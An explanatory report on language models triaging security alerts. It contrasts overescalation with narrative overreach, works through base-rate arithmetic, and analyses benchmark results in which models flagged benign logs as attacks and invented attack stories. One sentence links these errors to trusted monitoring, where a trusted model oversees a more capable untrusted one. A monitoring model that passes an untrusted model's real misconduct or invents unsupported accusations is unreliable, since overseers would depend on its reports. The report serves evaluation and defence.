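# Overescalation and narrative overreach in AI-driven security triage

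## What security triage is, and two ways an AI can get it wrong

Security triage is the first decision on an alert, which is a detection tool's warning that recorded activity on a computer or network matches a suspicious pattern. Whoever does the triage either closes the alert or passes it on for deeper investigation. In many organisations, this is the job of the security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors systems and investigates alerts. SOCs now use large language models for part of this work. These programs read and produce text, and they can also search an organisation's records if a developer connects them to the right software.

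Such models make two errors that are easy to confuse. Overescalation is an error in the decision. Escalating a case means passing it to a person or team with more time or authority, or triggering a protective action such as disconnecting a computer from the network. A model overescalates when the available evidence does not justify this. Narrative overreach is an error in the written account, where the model describes an attack with causes, intent or steps that the evidence does not establish. A model can also underescalate by closing the alert on a real attack. The same errors can arise in trusted monitoring, where a model that developers believe is safe reviews the actions of a more capable, less trusted model.

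### From detection rule to escalation

In an invented example, the Windows task scheduler on a computer in a company's accounts department starts a task at two in the morning. The task, named "wipe_history", runs a short script under SYSTEM, an account with almost unlimited rights on a Windows machine. The computer logs this and sends a copy of the entry to the SOC's central log database (a SIEM, short for security information and event management). There a detection rule compares incoming entries with a fixed pattern, in this case a script that the scheduler starts under SYSTEM from an unusual folder. The entry matches, so the rule produces an alert. The rule has no information about who set up the task or why.

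The alert goes to tier 1, the first stage of human or automated review. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a binary choice there between closing the alert and escalating it to tiers 2 and 3 for deeper analysis, and notes that a closed alert may receive no further review. A tier-1 analyst would read the alert, search the logs for other activity on the machine around two o'clock, look the machine up in the company's inventory, and then decide whether to close or escalate the alert.

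A language model can take over each of these steps. Google's product documentation, *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, describes a commercial agent, a model that chooses and runs its own searches. The agent first reads the alert and its metadata, and stops there if it classifies the alert as low risk. Otherwise it compares file fingerprints and internet addresses with databases of known malicious ones, looks up when they first appeared in the organisation's systems, and searches the network traffic. It also rebuilds the process tree, the record of which program started which. Then it plans and runs further searches to fill gaps in what it has gathered. Finally, it gives a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level and a written explanation. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average.

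What happens after the verdict depends on how much the customer has automated. Microsoft's triage agent closes an alert itself when its verdict is "False Positive" and leaves the incident open for an analyst when the verdict is "True Positive". It attaches an explanation in both cases. Google's customers can automate more. According to Google's *Triage and respond to cases*, a playbook (a scripted sequence of responses) can isolate a computer automatically if the agent's verdict is "Malicious" and only flag the case for review if it is "Suspicious". Customers can require human approval for such actions, but they don't have to. Without it, the agent's choice between those two verdicts can determine whether an employee has a working computer.

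### What the logs hold and what the account adds

Suppose a model investigates "wipe_history" and its searches return four facts. The table lists each fact with an inference the model might write down and a harmless explanation the fact doesn't rule out.

| Observed in the logs | Inferred in the account | Harmless explanation still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A task named "wipe_history" ran at 02:00 | Someone is destroying evidence | The IT department clears browser histories every night |
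| The script ran under SYSTEM | An intruder controls the machine | The company's management software runs its tasks under SYSTEM |
| The script deleted 40 files | The files recorded the intruder's activity | They were temporary files |
| At 02:02 the computer sent data to a file server inside the company | The intruder is moving on to a second machine | The nightly backup starts at 02:02 |

The inferences in the middle column are all possible, but none follows from the evidence. Together they look stronger than they are because an intruder would explain all four rows, but so would a nightly maintenance routine. The facts that would distinguish the two explanations are missing: who created the task and when, whether the same task runs on every computer in the department, and what the script contains.

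A careful account would give the four observations and then these open questions. An overreaching one might read: "An attacker with SYSTEM privileges destroyed forensic evidence before moving to the file server." The privileges, the deletion and the server are in the logs, but the model added the attacker, the idea that the deleted material was evidence, and the purpose behind each step. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model examining harmless records made a similar leap, calling the running of a task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence" in the case.

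Many of these systems are also meant to join separate events into a story. Google's agent builds an attack narrative from separate alerts, according to the company's description in TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. The research system in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) links distinct events into "causal narratives" of an attack's progress over time. This is useful because a real intruder leaves traces on several machines, and an analyst who takes the alerts one at a time may never connect them. But an instruction to connect events gives a model no basis for deciding when they are unrelated. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, assume that models writing reports often produce invented or weakly supported content, and they propose checking every generated statement against the underlying system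 evidence.

### A right verdict with a wrong story, and the reverse

In a variant of the invented case, an intruder really did create "wipe_history", to remove the traces of a program that mines cryptocurrency, but the transfer at 02:02 was still the backup. A model that escalates this case is right to do so, but the overreaching account above is still wrong because nobody moved to the file server. Responders who believe the account may take the file server offline and spend the day on it while the mining program keeps running.

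Now suppose the task belongs to the IT department and is listed in the company's inventory, which the model could have searched. The model escalates anyway, with this note: "A task with an unusual name ran under SYSTEM. I have not established who created it, and it may be legitimate." Nothing in the note is overstated, but the escalation was needless because one search would have settled the question. An analyst still has to review the case, though the cautious wording makes that easier.

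Strictly, whether an escalation is needless depends on the evidence available at the time, so an escalation can be reasonable even if the activity later turns out to be harmless. If the inventory had been out of date and the script unreadable, passing "wipe_history" to tier 2 might have been right. Experiments usually can't judge escalations this way. They label each case as attack or harmless and count every flagged harmless case as an error, which is a workable approximation of overescalation.

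Human analysts can reach the right verdict on an alert without being able to explain it correctly. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases drawn from that SOC's own alerts and asked them to decide whether each was a true or a false alarm and to explain why in their own words. Of the 72 decisions, 60 were correct, but only 22 of those came with a correct explanation; 35 came with a wrong or vague one, and 3 with none. In one case, harmless traffic from software developers' machines, 11 of the 12 analysts reached the right verdict, but only one of them could give the actual reason.

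The researchers put vague and invented explanations in a single category, although vagueness is the lesser fault, so their figures give no rate of narrative overreach. They also never counted an explanation as correct when the verdict was wrong, so they could not find cases where a sound explanation accompanied a wrong verdict. Still, scoring only the verdicts would have given these analysts 83% and left the problem with their reasons undetected.

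### Measuring the decisions

Researchers assess triage decisions with a few standard measures. Here, a "flagged" case is one that the model judged to be an attack and escalated.

- **Recall** is the share of real attacks that the model flags.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the model flags as attacks.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks.
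- **F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't earn a high F1 by being good at only one of them.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision, as both concern false alarms. The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless cases that the model flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged cases that are real attacks, and flagged cases are all that the tier-2 analyst gets. Converting one to the other requires the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real attacks.

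Bayes' rule supplies the connection. Write A for "this case is a real attack" and F for "the model flags it". Precision is the probability of A given F:

P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / P(F)

Flags come from two sources, real attacks and harmless cases, so the denominator is the sum of both:

P(F) = P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)

P(F | A) is recall, P(F | not A) is the false positive rate and P(A) is the base rate. Substituting gives

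precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Now take 10,000 alerts of which 10 are real attacks, and a model with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 9 of the 10 attacks. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless alerts, which is about 500. Precision is 9 out of roughly 509, or 1.8%, and the F1 score is about 0.03. An analyst who opens the escalated cases in random order will go through more than fifty harmless ones, on average, for each real attack. The model is nonetheless right about 95% of all the alerts. (A program that closed everything would be right about 99.9% of them, which is why overall accuracy is close to useless here.)

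Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters.

| Assumptions, for 10,000 alerts | True escalations | False escalations | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 attacks, 90% recall, 5% false positive rate | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 10 | about 500 | 2.0% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| Half of all alerts are attacks | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

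Perfect recall barely raises the share of escalations that are real. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold raises it a good deal, but most escalations are still false. For half of the escalations to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The last row shows the same model as the first, tested on a set with as many attacks as harmless cases. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 95% precision from that test.

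Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that each touch ten records, giving a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. That share depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. A more realistic detection rate of 70% lowers it only to 58%, while a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

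Axelsson also worried that operators who see mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all of them. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, and conceded that nobody had yet run the experiment in intrusion detection.

### How rare real attacks are

Axelsson had to guess his base rate, and he was counting raw log records. Alerts should contain a higher share of attacks, since a detection rule has already filtered out the ordinary traffic, but the best published measurement suggests that the share can still be very low. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses 115 million alerts from the network monitoring tool of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering just over four years between 2018 and 2022. The load on the center's nine-member SOC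 averaged 134,000 alerts a day up to August 2020 and 24,000 a day from December 2020, by which time the SOC had installed a system that blocks some attackers automatically.

The researchers worked out why each of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period had fired. True attacks, meaning those that compromised a system or caused damage, triggered 1,114 of them, about 0.01%. At that base rate, the model from the worked example would have a precision of about 0.2%.

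The 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one. In that attack, an intruder entered a badly configured database server in November 2021 and used it to scan other machines. The first alert came at 03:44, after the break-in, and an analyst recognised the incident at 07:11. A triage model could have closed hundreds of these alerts and still caught the attack by escalating one. Another attack produced only one alert, so a model that wrongly closed that alert would have missed the attack.

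Almost all the other alerts that the researchers could explain fell into two groups. Attack attempts, 27% of the total, came from attackers who tried and failed; most were scans of the network for weak points. The researchers identified them from the automatic blocking system, which acts only on patterns that the SOC considers near-certain. Benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate in that organisation, made up 49%. Security firms hired to test the center's defences set off 2.7 million alerts, and partner organisations' websites on the center's own machines set off 1.4 million. About 2.6 million more were failures in the logging system, which have little to do with security. The researchers and two of the SOC's analysts built the list of benign triggers largely by hand, under strict rules, so 49% is a lower bound. The remaining 24% of alerts had no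 known cause.

A benign trigger differs from a false positive in the narrow sense, where the rule itself misfires. When analysts close a case in Microsoft Sentinel, they must choose between options that include "Benign Positive – suspicious but expected" and "False Positive – incorrect alert logic". Measurements of a triage model don't make this distinction. If the model escalates a benign trigger as an attack, that counts towards its false positive rate, even though the rule worked as its author intended. In the version where the IT department owns "wipe_history", it is a benign trigger, but nothing in the alert itself would show this.

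Attack attempts are harder to classify. They are malicious, so a model that labels them "attack" is correct, but the SOC has already blocked them and an analyst gains little from seeing each one. If they count as real attacks, the base rate in these data rises from 0.01% to 27%, and the precision of the model in the worked example rises from 0.2% to about 87%, with the same recall and false positive rate. Any published precision figure for a triage system therefore depends heavily on what its testers counted as an attack.

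These shares come from one research center with an unusually open network, and they cover only network alerts. Alerts from software on individual computers may have a different mix. The network alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The SOC learned of those four from account owners or from other people and tools.

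## AuditBench: harmless system logs read as attacks

Anand and colleagues tested language models on logs from individual computers using AuditBench, a benchmark released in June 2026. (Anthropic uses the same name for an unrelated benchmark of tools that audit AI models.) The logs record which files each program opens, which other programs it starts and which network connections it makes. The benchmark has 51 scenarios, each a stretch of log. An attack takes place in 36 of them, and the other 15 are harmless.

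The researchers recorded 25 scenarios by carrying out known attack techniques or ordinary computer work on virtual machines. They took the other 26 from OpTC, a large set of logs from a 2019 exercise run for DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA's *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)*, the description published with the data, the exercise took place at the National Cyber Range, a test facility. It used between 500 and 1,000 Windows machines, and software simulated their users by editing documents, sending email and browsing the web. On three days, testers broke into some of the machines. In *Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset*, Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin (2021) counted 17.4 billion events in the data, fewer than 300,000 of them malicious.

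In triage, one of AuditBench's four tasks, the model reads the log around an alert and decides whether an attack took place. In each of the other three, it looks for a particular step of a break-in: persistence (a change that lets an intruder return later), lateral movement (a jump from one machine to another) or exfiltration (the theft of data). The researchers ran all four tasks on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

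### Chunks and scoring

One of the harmless OpTC scenarios covers 60 seconds on a single machine and has 10,950 lines, too many for some of the models to read at once. The researchers therefore split every log into chunks of 400 lines, each 100,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and gave the model one chunk at a time. The lines are in a condensed format called "edge", in which each line links two things, such as a program and a file it read. For some of the lab scenarios, the researchers also tested the raw logs in chunks of 1,000 lines. The model rates what it finds as low, medium or high suspicion, and only "high" counts as flagging an attack.

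In an attack scenario, a model gets full credit for triage if it flags any chunk, even one that contains no part of the attack. In a harmless scenario, each flagged chunk counts as a separate false positive. Recall is therefore measured per scenario and the false positive rate per chunk.

| Model | Lab attacks caught | Harmless lab chunks flagged | OpTC attacks caught | Harmless OpTC chunks flagged |
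| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 (14%) | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8.3%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8.3%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) |

All five models caught every OpTC attack, but for the Gemini models this is close to meaningless. The OpTC attack scenarios are three to seven chunks long, so a program that ignored the logs and flagged 80% of chunks at random would catch all five attacks in 99% of trials. A program that flagged 8.3% at random would do so in about 0.5% of trials. Perfect recall is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can tell these attacks from ordinary activity, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro can.

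The harmless lab sessions were mundane. In one, a user looks through folders, browses the web, reads email and plays Sudoku. That session fills four chunks, and each Gemini model left only three harmless lab chunks unflagged, so each model must have rated at least one of the four as highly suspicious.

When given the same five sessions as raw logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 7 of 32 chunks (22%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 2 (6%), and both still caught the three attacks in that format. The activity was identical, so something about the condensed lines caused most of the 86%. GPT-5 made no false accusations on the raw logs but missed one of the three attacks.

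Results in the other tasks varied. On the OpTC logs, GPT-5 found both data thefts and reported no false ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found both and reported 22 that hadn't happened. Lateral movement was hard for every model. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 7 of the 19 jumps between machines and reported 30 false ones; GPT-5 found one and reported three false ones. (The published false positive rate for those 30 errors is 0.05%, because in these tasks the researchers divide by the number of log lines.)

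### How chunk errors accumulate

Analysts investigate cases, and a case usually covers many chunks. Let p be the chance that a model flags a harmless chunk. If errors on different chunks are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n harmless chunks is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At GPT-5's rate of 8.3% per harmless chunk, the chance of a false accusation over ten chunks is 1 − 0.917^10, or about 58%. The harmless OpTC scenarios range from 3 to 28 chunks, so the chance runs from 23% for the shortest to 91% for the longest, which covers one minute on one computer. To keep it below 5% for the longest, the model could flag no more than one harmless chunk in about 550.

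Errors are probably not independent, though, because a script that triggers a false flag in one chunk may run again in the next. If errors cluster this way, fewer cases contain an error than independence would imply. GPT-5's 12 false flags could all be in one scenario or spread across all ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting chunks gives a lower bound on the number of affected scenarios without assuming independence. It left 29 harmless OpTC chunks unflagged. The four shortest scenarios have 25 chunks in total and the five shortest have 38, so at most four scenarios can be free of false flags, and at least six of the ten must contain one.

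The researchers varied chunk size only for the two Gemini models. Larger chunks didn't help either one, even though they mean fewer chances to err. On the harmless lab logs, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 67% of chunks at 200 lines, 86% at 400, 91% at 800 and all of them at 1,600. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 74% to 100%. At the largest size, both models flagged all five harmless sessions as attacks.

The scoring also has an odd effect on F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 for triage on OpTC is 0.08, which is based on five caught scenarios and 116 flagged chunks. If it had flagged all ten harmless scenarios and the researchers had counted scenarios instead of chunks, its F1 would have been 0.5. Both numbers are valid, but an SOC that merges all flags from one case into one escalation would see results closer to 0.5.

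### Prompts and the meaning of "medium"

The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt. The second told the model to act as a security expert and weigh the evidence before deciding, and in three of the tasks it described attacker behaviour more precisely. This version worked well for persistence and exfiltration. GPT-5 mini's F1 for exfiltration rose from 0.12 to 0.62 across both sets of logs, mostly because it produced fewer false positives. Anand and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more specific instructions, which also named common harmless causes such as temporary files.

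For triage, the researchers found nothing similar to clarify, and the results were mixed. Llama 4 Maverick's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, and the scores of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. The researchers left GPT-5 out of this comparison because of its cost. The results fit the idea that a prompt helps when its author can list what is harmless in advance, although the second version changed several things at once.

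All these results count only "high" on the three-level suspicion scale as a flag. If "medium" counts as well, false flags on the 166 harmless chunks in the two sets rise from 24 to 134 for Llama 4 Maverick, from 15 to 62 for GPT-5, and from 12 to 50 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini also catches the three lab attacks it had missed. The other four models had already caught all ten attacks, so they gain only false alarms. Llama 4 Maverick's low false positive rate therefore depends on whether an SOC counts "medium" as a flag.

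### Suspicion from names and sequences

To find out what misled the models, the researchers checked the models' written reasoning against the logs for the 19 false positives shared by at least four of the five models. All 19 came from OpTC. Fourteen were triage errors, four concerned persistence and one concerned lateral movement. In 18 cases, the reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. In 17, it relied on the sequence of events, so at least 16 involved both.

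A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its verdict, although it is what an analyst would read. Running the same logs with the files renamed would be a better test, but AuditBench doesn't include that test.

In the "clear_logs" case, one of the persistence errors, a scheduled task of that name ran DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat under SYSTEM. GPT-5 wrote that the file's name "implies deletion of security log archives", which is a fair reading. But in the passages that Anand and colleagues quote, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro cites an actual deletion or evidence of who set up the task. The name also has little bearing on the question in the prompt. A scheduled task can keep an intruder's program running, but deleting logs doesn't give anyone a way back in. GPT-5's wording is more careful than Gemini 2.5 Pro's "most damning evidence", yet both models gave the highest rating,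 so software that acts on the rating would have treated the two responses alike.

In one triage error, GPT-5 mini's output cited a script named invis.vbs and two batch files, login_keys_64bit.bat and popup_keys_64bit.bat, and described their names as "strongly suggesting credential or keycapture behavior". In a case with some of the same files, Gemini 2.5 Flash's output described the Windows desktop starting the program that runs Visual Basic scripts, which then started invis.vbs and login_keys_64bit.bat. It described this sequence as typical of keylogging, the secret recording of what someone types. The quoted reasoning includes no recorded keystrokes, stolen passwords or data leaving the machine.

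invis.vbs and DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat were probably part of the harmless automation that simulated users. Both sat under a folder called C:\ncr, and NCR is DARPA's abbreviation for the National Cyber Range. The simulation had to log in and type, and a script that types a login could reasonably be called "login_keys". *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC* (Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud, 2025) reproduces a log entry from two days before the first attack, in which a process under SYSTEM deletes a task named "KickoffAutoLoginRandom". That task looks like the same kind of automation. This explanation remains a guess because the harmless activity in OpTC has no documentation.

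The models knew none of this, and a human analyst new to the test range might also have been suspicious. Such suspicion would justify a "medium". Under the second version of the exfiltration prompt, for example, the model should use "high" only for behaviour that is highly likely to come from an attacker.

File names carry some information. The DFIR Report (2024), a site that analyses real intrusions, describes an attacker's toolkit that included clearlog.bat, a script for erasing Windows event logs. How much such a name should count depends on how much more often intruders use it than administrators do, and a model can't estimate that from 400 lines of log. Attackers also choose their own file names, and the same toolkit used backup.bat to delete backups. AuditBench has no attacks designed to evade language models, so it doesn't measure how often a bland name would cause them to miss an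 attack.

Sequences are also weak evidence, because everything that happens on a computer is part of one. Gemini 2.5 Flash called it "highly alarming" that a script had run under SYSTEM from command prompts started by svchost.exe and two other Windows programs. But svchost.exe hosts the task scheduler, so the chain begins with it for many scheduled scripts, harmless or not. Some of the chains may not be real. Majorczyk and colleagues found that about 4% of the events in OpTC's host logs have errors in the identifiers that link an event to the process behind it, and that these errors affect 40% of processes.

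*Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) found similar mistakes on other DARPA logs, in the published reports of OCR-APT, a research tool that uses a language model to write up suspicious parts of a log. The tool had misread routine commands on FreeBSD machines. It described vmstat, which displays memory and processor use, as "internal reconnaissance", and a job called 411.pkg-backup as fileless execution, privilege escalation and persistence. The name "pkg-backup" isn't alarming, so alarming names can't be the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the model's lack of information about what is normal on the system in question. When they built their own tool and removed its parts one at a time, they found that the records of normal behaviour contributed most to the quality of its accounts.

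### Good explanations of true attacks

AuditBench also scores the models' explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores are fairly high, averaging 3.79 for triage and between 4.23 and 4.64 for the other tasks. A second language model assigned them by checking each explanation against a description of the attack. Two of the researchers rated 30 explanations by hand and gave slightly higher scores.

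These averages cover only true positives, because a harmless chunk has no attack description to compare an explanation with. A model that wrote "someone is stealing credentials with a hidden script" about every chunk would score well on the chunks where that was true, and its explanations of harmless chunks would receive no score. The two triage sets have 57 chunks from attack scenarios, so at most 57 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's triage explanations received a score. The model also flagged 134 harmless chunks as attacks, and any attack it described in those chunks had not happened.

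Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash have the lowest explanation scores for triage, about 3.4 and 3.3, compared with 4.0 for GPT-5. This is possibly because they also flagged harmless chunks of attack scenarios and then described an attack that wasn't there.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The models mostly did not share the same false positives. Across the four tasks, 350 false positives each came from only one or two models, while 19 each came from four or five. Anand and colleagues suggest that security teams might reduce false alarms by combining several models.

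The results are less encouraging for triage because the models often raise false alarms on the same chunks. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 133 of the 166 harmless chunks and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 134, so they must have both flagged at least 101 of them. A rule that escalates only when at least four of the five models agree would still have produced the 14 shared false alarms on OpTC, two more than GPT-5 produced alone. At most one model failed to flag each of those 14 chunks, so GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or both must have flagged each one. At least 14 of the 24 false flags from those two models on OpTC were therefore on chunks that most of the other models also flagged. Voting removes errors that only the more suspicious models make, but it leaves many of the more cautious models' errors because the other models make them too.

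### How far the results reach

Some of the false positives may not be errors. The researchers concede that four of the 19 are hard to judge without outside knowledge. These include switching off system integrity checks, changing Outlook's anti-spam settings and opening a network connection from PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool. A tier-1 analyst might be right to escalate one of these on the evidence available. But even if all four were triage cases and GPT-5 had flagged every one, it would still have 8 false flags on 141 chunks, or 5.7%.

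More generally, OpTC's labels may be unreliable. Majorczyk and colleagues tested an existing attack detector on one OpTC machine and got a precision of 0.14 with one set of labels and 0.99 with their own. They also found machines whose contact with the attackers' server is missing from the official record. However, OpTC doesn't include host logs for those machines, so they can't be among AuditBench's harmless scenarios. Five of the ten harmless OpTC scenarios also date from before the first attack. AuditBench built these around false alarms from a conventional detector, so they closely match real triage.

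OpTC's simulated users are another weakness. Few companies run scripts that imitate employees, so logs from a normal network might contain fewer strange names. This could explain part of the false alarm rate on OpTC, but it can't explain why the Gemini models flagged 86% of the chunks from ordinary lab sessions.

The samples are small. The 145 harmless OpTC chunks come from less than seven minutes of logs on at most eight machines, so they amount to far fewer than 145 independent tests. Each triage set has only five attacks, and a model that caught 55% of such attacks would still catch all five about one time in 20. The gap between 12 and 116 false flags on the same chunks is too wide for chance alone to explain, but GPT-5's false-flag rate of 8.3% could easily be several points higher or lower on other machines.

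All five models date from 2025 and have newer successors. No rerun of AuditBench on 2026 models seems to have been published, so its error rates may not reflect current systems. Two later benchmarks test related skills. One of them, *DiagChain* (2026), has six models reconstruct attacks from evidence. The smaller models more often lost evidence they had already seen, while larger models and those with enhanced reasoning more often put events in the wrong order, which is a concern for accounts that depend on sequence.

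*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) tested whether eight models could tell how far an attack had progressed from each of 216 log excerpts. One of the four possible answers was that the evidence didn't support any particular stage. The best model was right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and some correct answers came with faulty reasoning. Every log came from an attack, so the benchmark could not measure how often the models would mistake harmless activity for an attack.

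## SecAlertBench: false alarms on real company alerts and what they cost

The harmless activity in AuditBench came from lab machines and a military test range. *SecAlertBench* uses alerts from the SOCs of three large companies, so it is closer to what a tier-1 analyst sees. It contains 8,322 alerts of 241 types, all from tools that inspect network traffic, such as intrusion detection systems and web application firewalls. Of these, 2,496 are labeled "Attack" and 5,826 "Non-Attack". The researchers tested how well 16 language models could tell the two apart. The average recall was 79.71%, and the average false positive rate was 44.13%.

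The model receives each alert on its own. A record typically includes the name of the detection rule, the web request that triggered it and the server's reply. To protect the companies, the researchers removed all timestamps and replaced the internet addresses with random ones. A model therefore can't determine that a request came from the company's own security scanner, or that the same machine has sent it every night for a year. Commercial agents such as Google's can search for this information. The 44% is therefore the error rate of a first reading, and a fuller investigation might correct many of the errors.

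Rule names may cause some of those errors. A harmless alert carries the same rule name as a real attack of the same type. In the benchmark's published example, that name is (in translation) "Apache Log4j2 remote code execution vulnerability". The models in AuditBench relied heavily on alarming names. The 16 models in SecAlertBench may have done so too, but averages can't show whether they did.

### An F1 score close to that of flagging everything

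The models' average F1 score of 70.92% comes from a test in which half the alerts are attacks, since the sample command for the main test draws 1,000 alerts from each class. The published averages fit that mix. With equal classes, a recall of 79.71% and a false positive rate of 44.13% give a precision of 64% and an F1 of 71%.

On such a sample, a program that flagged every alert without reading it would have an F1 of 67%. The table uses the 16 averages as if they came from one model and shows what happens as attacks become rarer.

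| Share of alerts that are attacks | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (the test sample) | 64% | 71% | 67% |
| 30% (the full dataset) | 44% | 56% | 46% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

In the last row, 10,000 alerts include 100 attacks. The average model catches 80 of them and also escalates about 4,370 harmless alerts. An escalated alert therefore has a 1.8% chance of being an attack, compared with 1% for all alerts, so the model's verdict adds only a little information.

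The 1% is an assumption, and published estimates vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a triage system of several cooperating models, cites research in which false alarms approach 99% of all alerts, but also industry reports that put them at 40–45%. If true attacks made up 0.01% of alerts, as Yang and colleagues measured, only about one flag in 5,500 would be real.

### What counts as an attack

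An alert can be labeled "Attack" even if nobody broke in. The published example is a request that tries to exploit a serious flaw, made public in 2021, in the widely used logging software Log4j. The request contains an address from which a vulnerable server would fetch the attacker's code. The web server refused to process the request and replied "400 Bad Request". The attack could still have succeeded if another program logged the text and acted on it, but the record contains no sign that it did.

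Yang and colleagues would probably call this an attack attempt, but a model that flags it is still marked correct. The average recall of 80% therefore doesn't measure the share of break-ins the models would catch. If many of the 2,496 attacks are failed attempts like this one, an even smaller share of escalations would lead an analyst to a compromised machine than the precision figures suggest.

### Simple classifiers as rivals

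An average over 16 models can hide large differences between them. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) give separate results for eight models in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, using a much smaller set of alerts from a lab network of six virtual machines. They collected 74 harmless alerts, most of them before any attack. Some came from ordinary background activity and others from actions that looked suspicious, such as an administrator mistyping a password or an employee running a "mouse mover" script to stop the screen from locking. Another 104 alerts came from simulated attacks. In a two-sentence prompt, they asked the model to classify each alert as a true or false positive and give it a priority.

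For comparison, the researchers trained three conventional classifiers on the text of the alerts. The best was a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each word and adds them up. The last column of the table applies each system's error rates to a base rate of 1%.

| System | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Precision at a 1% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | 96% | 91% | 74% | 1.1% |
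| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 73% | 77% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 70% | 77% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 93% | 34% | 86% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 92% | 54% | 80% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83% | 55% | 74% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 30% | 73% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 56% | 11% | 68% | 5.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 89% | 14% | 90% | 6.3% |

The eight language models average 85% recall and a 52% false positive rate, not far from the SecAlertBench figures. F1 is again a poor guide, since flagging all 178 alerts would score 74%, the same as Olmo 3. DeepSeek-Reasoner has the lowest F1 in the table, but if 1% of alerts were real attacks, its flags would be right more often than those of any other language model, though it would miss nearly half of the attacks.

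The support vector machine beat every language model on F1 with a tiny fraction of the computation, but it had the advantage of training on labelled alerts from the same lab, while the language models had seen no labelled examples. The researchers trained it on four fifths of the alerts and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every alert. The support vector machine may also have learned traces of the lab, such as the wording of a particular attack kit, that would be useless in another company. The result doesn't show that language models are worse at this kind of work in general, but an SOC with a few hundred labelled alerts of its own should try a simple classifier before it pays for anything else.

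All eight language models are old by late 2026, and none of them could look anything up.

### Inflated priority

Assigning too high a priority is a form of overescalation. Rieger and colleagues point out that a "high" or "critical" rating is the usual threshold for sending a case to tier 2 or 3. GPT-4o mini gave one of these ratings to 25 of the 30 alerts that warranted it and to 69 of the 148 that didn't. Olmo 3 gave one to all 30 and to 123 of the other 148. Across the eight models tested, precision on these two levels ranged from 16% to 27%.

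These figures probably exaggerate the problem because the researchers treated the detection tool's severity level, which they hid from the models, as the correct priority. The tool rated 136 of the 178 alerts "low" and only 42 higher. Since 104 alerts came from attacks, at least 62 of those must have been rated "low". GPT-4o mini rated 117 of the "low" alerts too high by this standard, but at least 43 of them came from attacks, and many analysts would agree that those deserved a higher priority.

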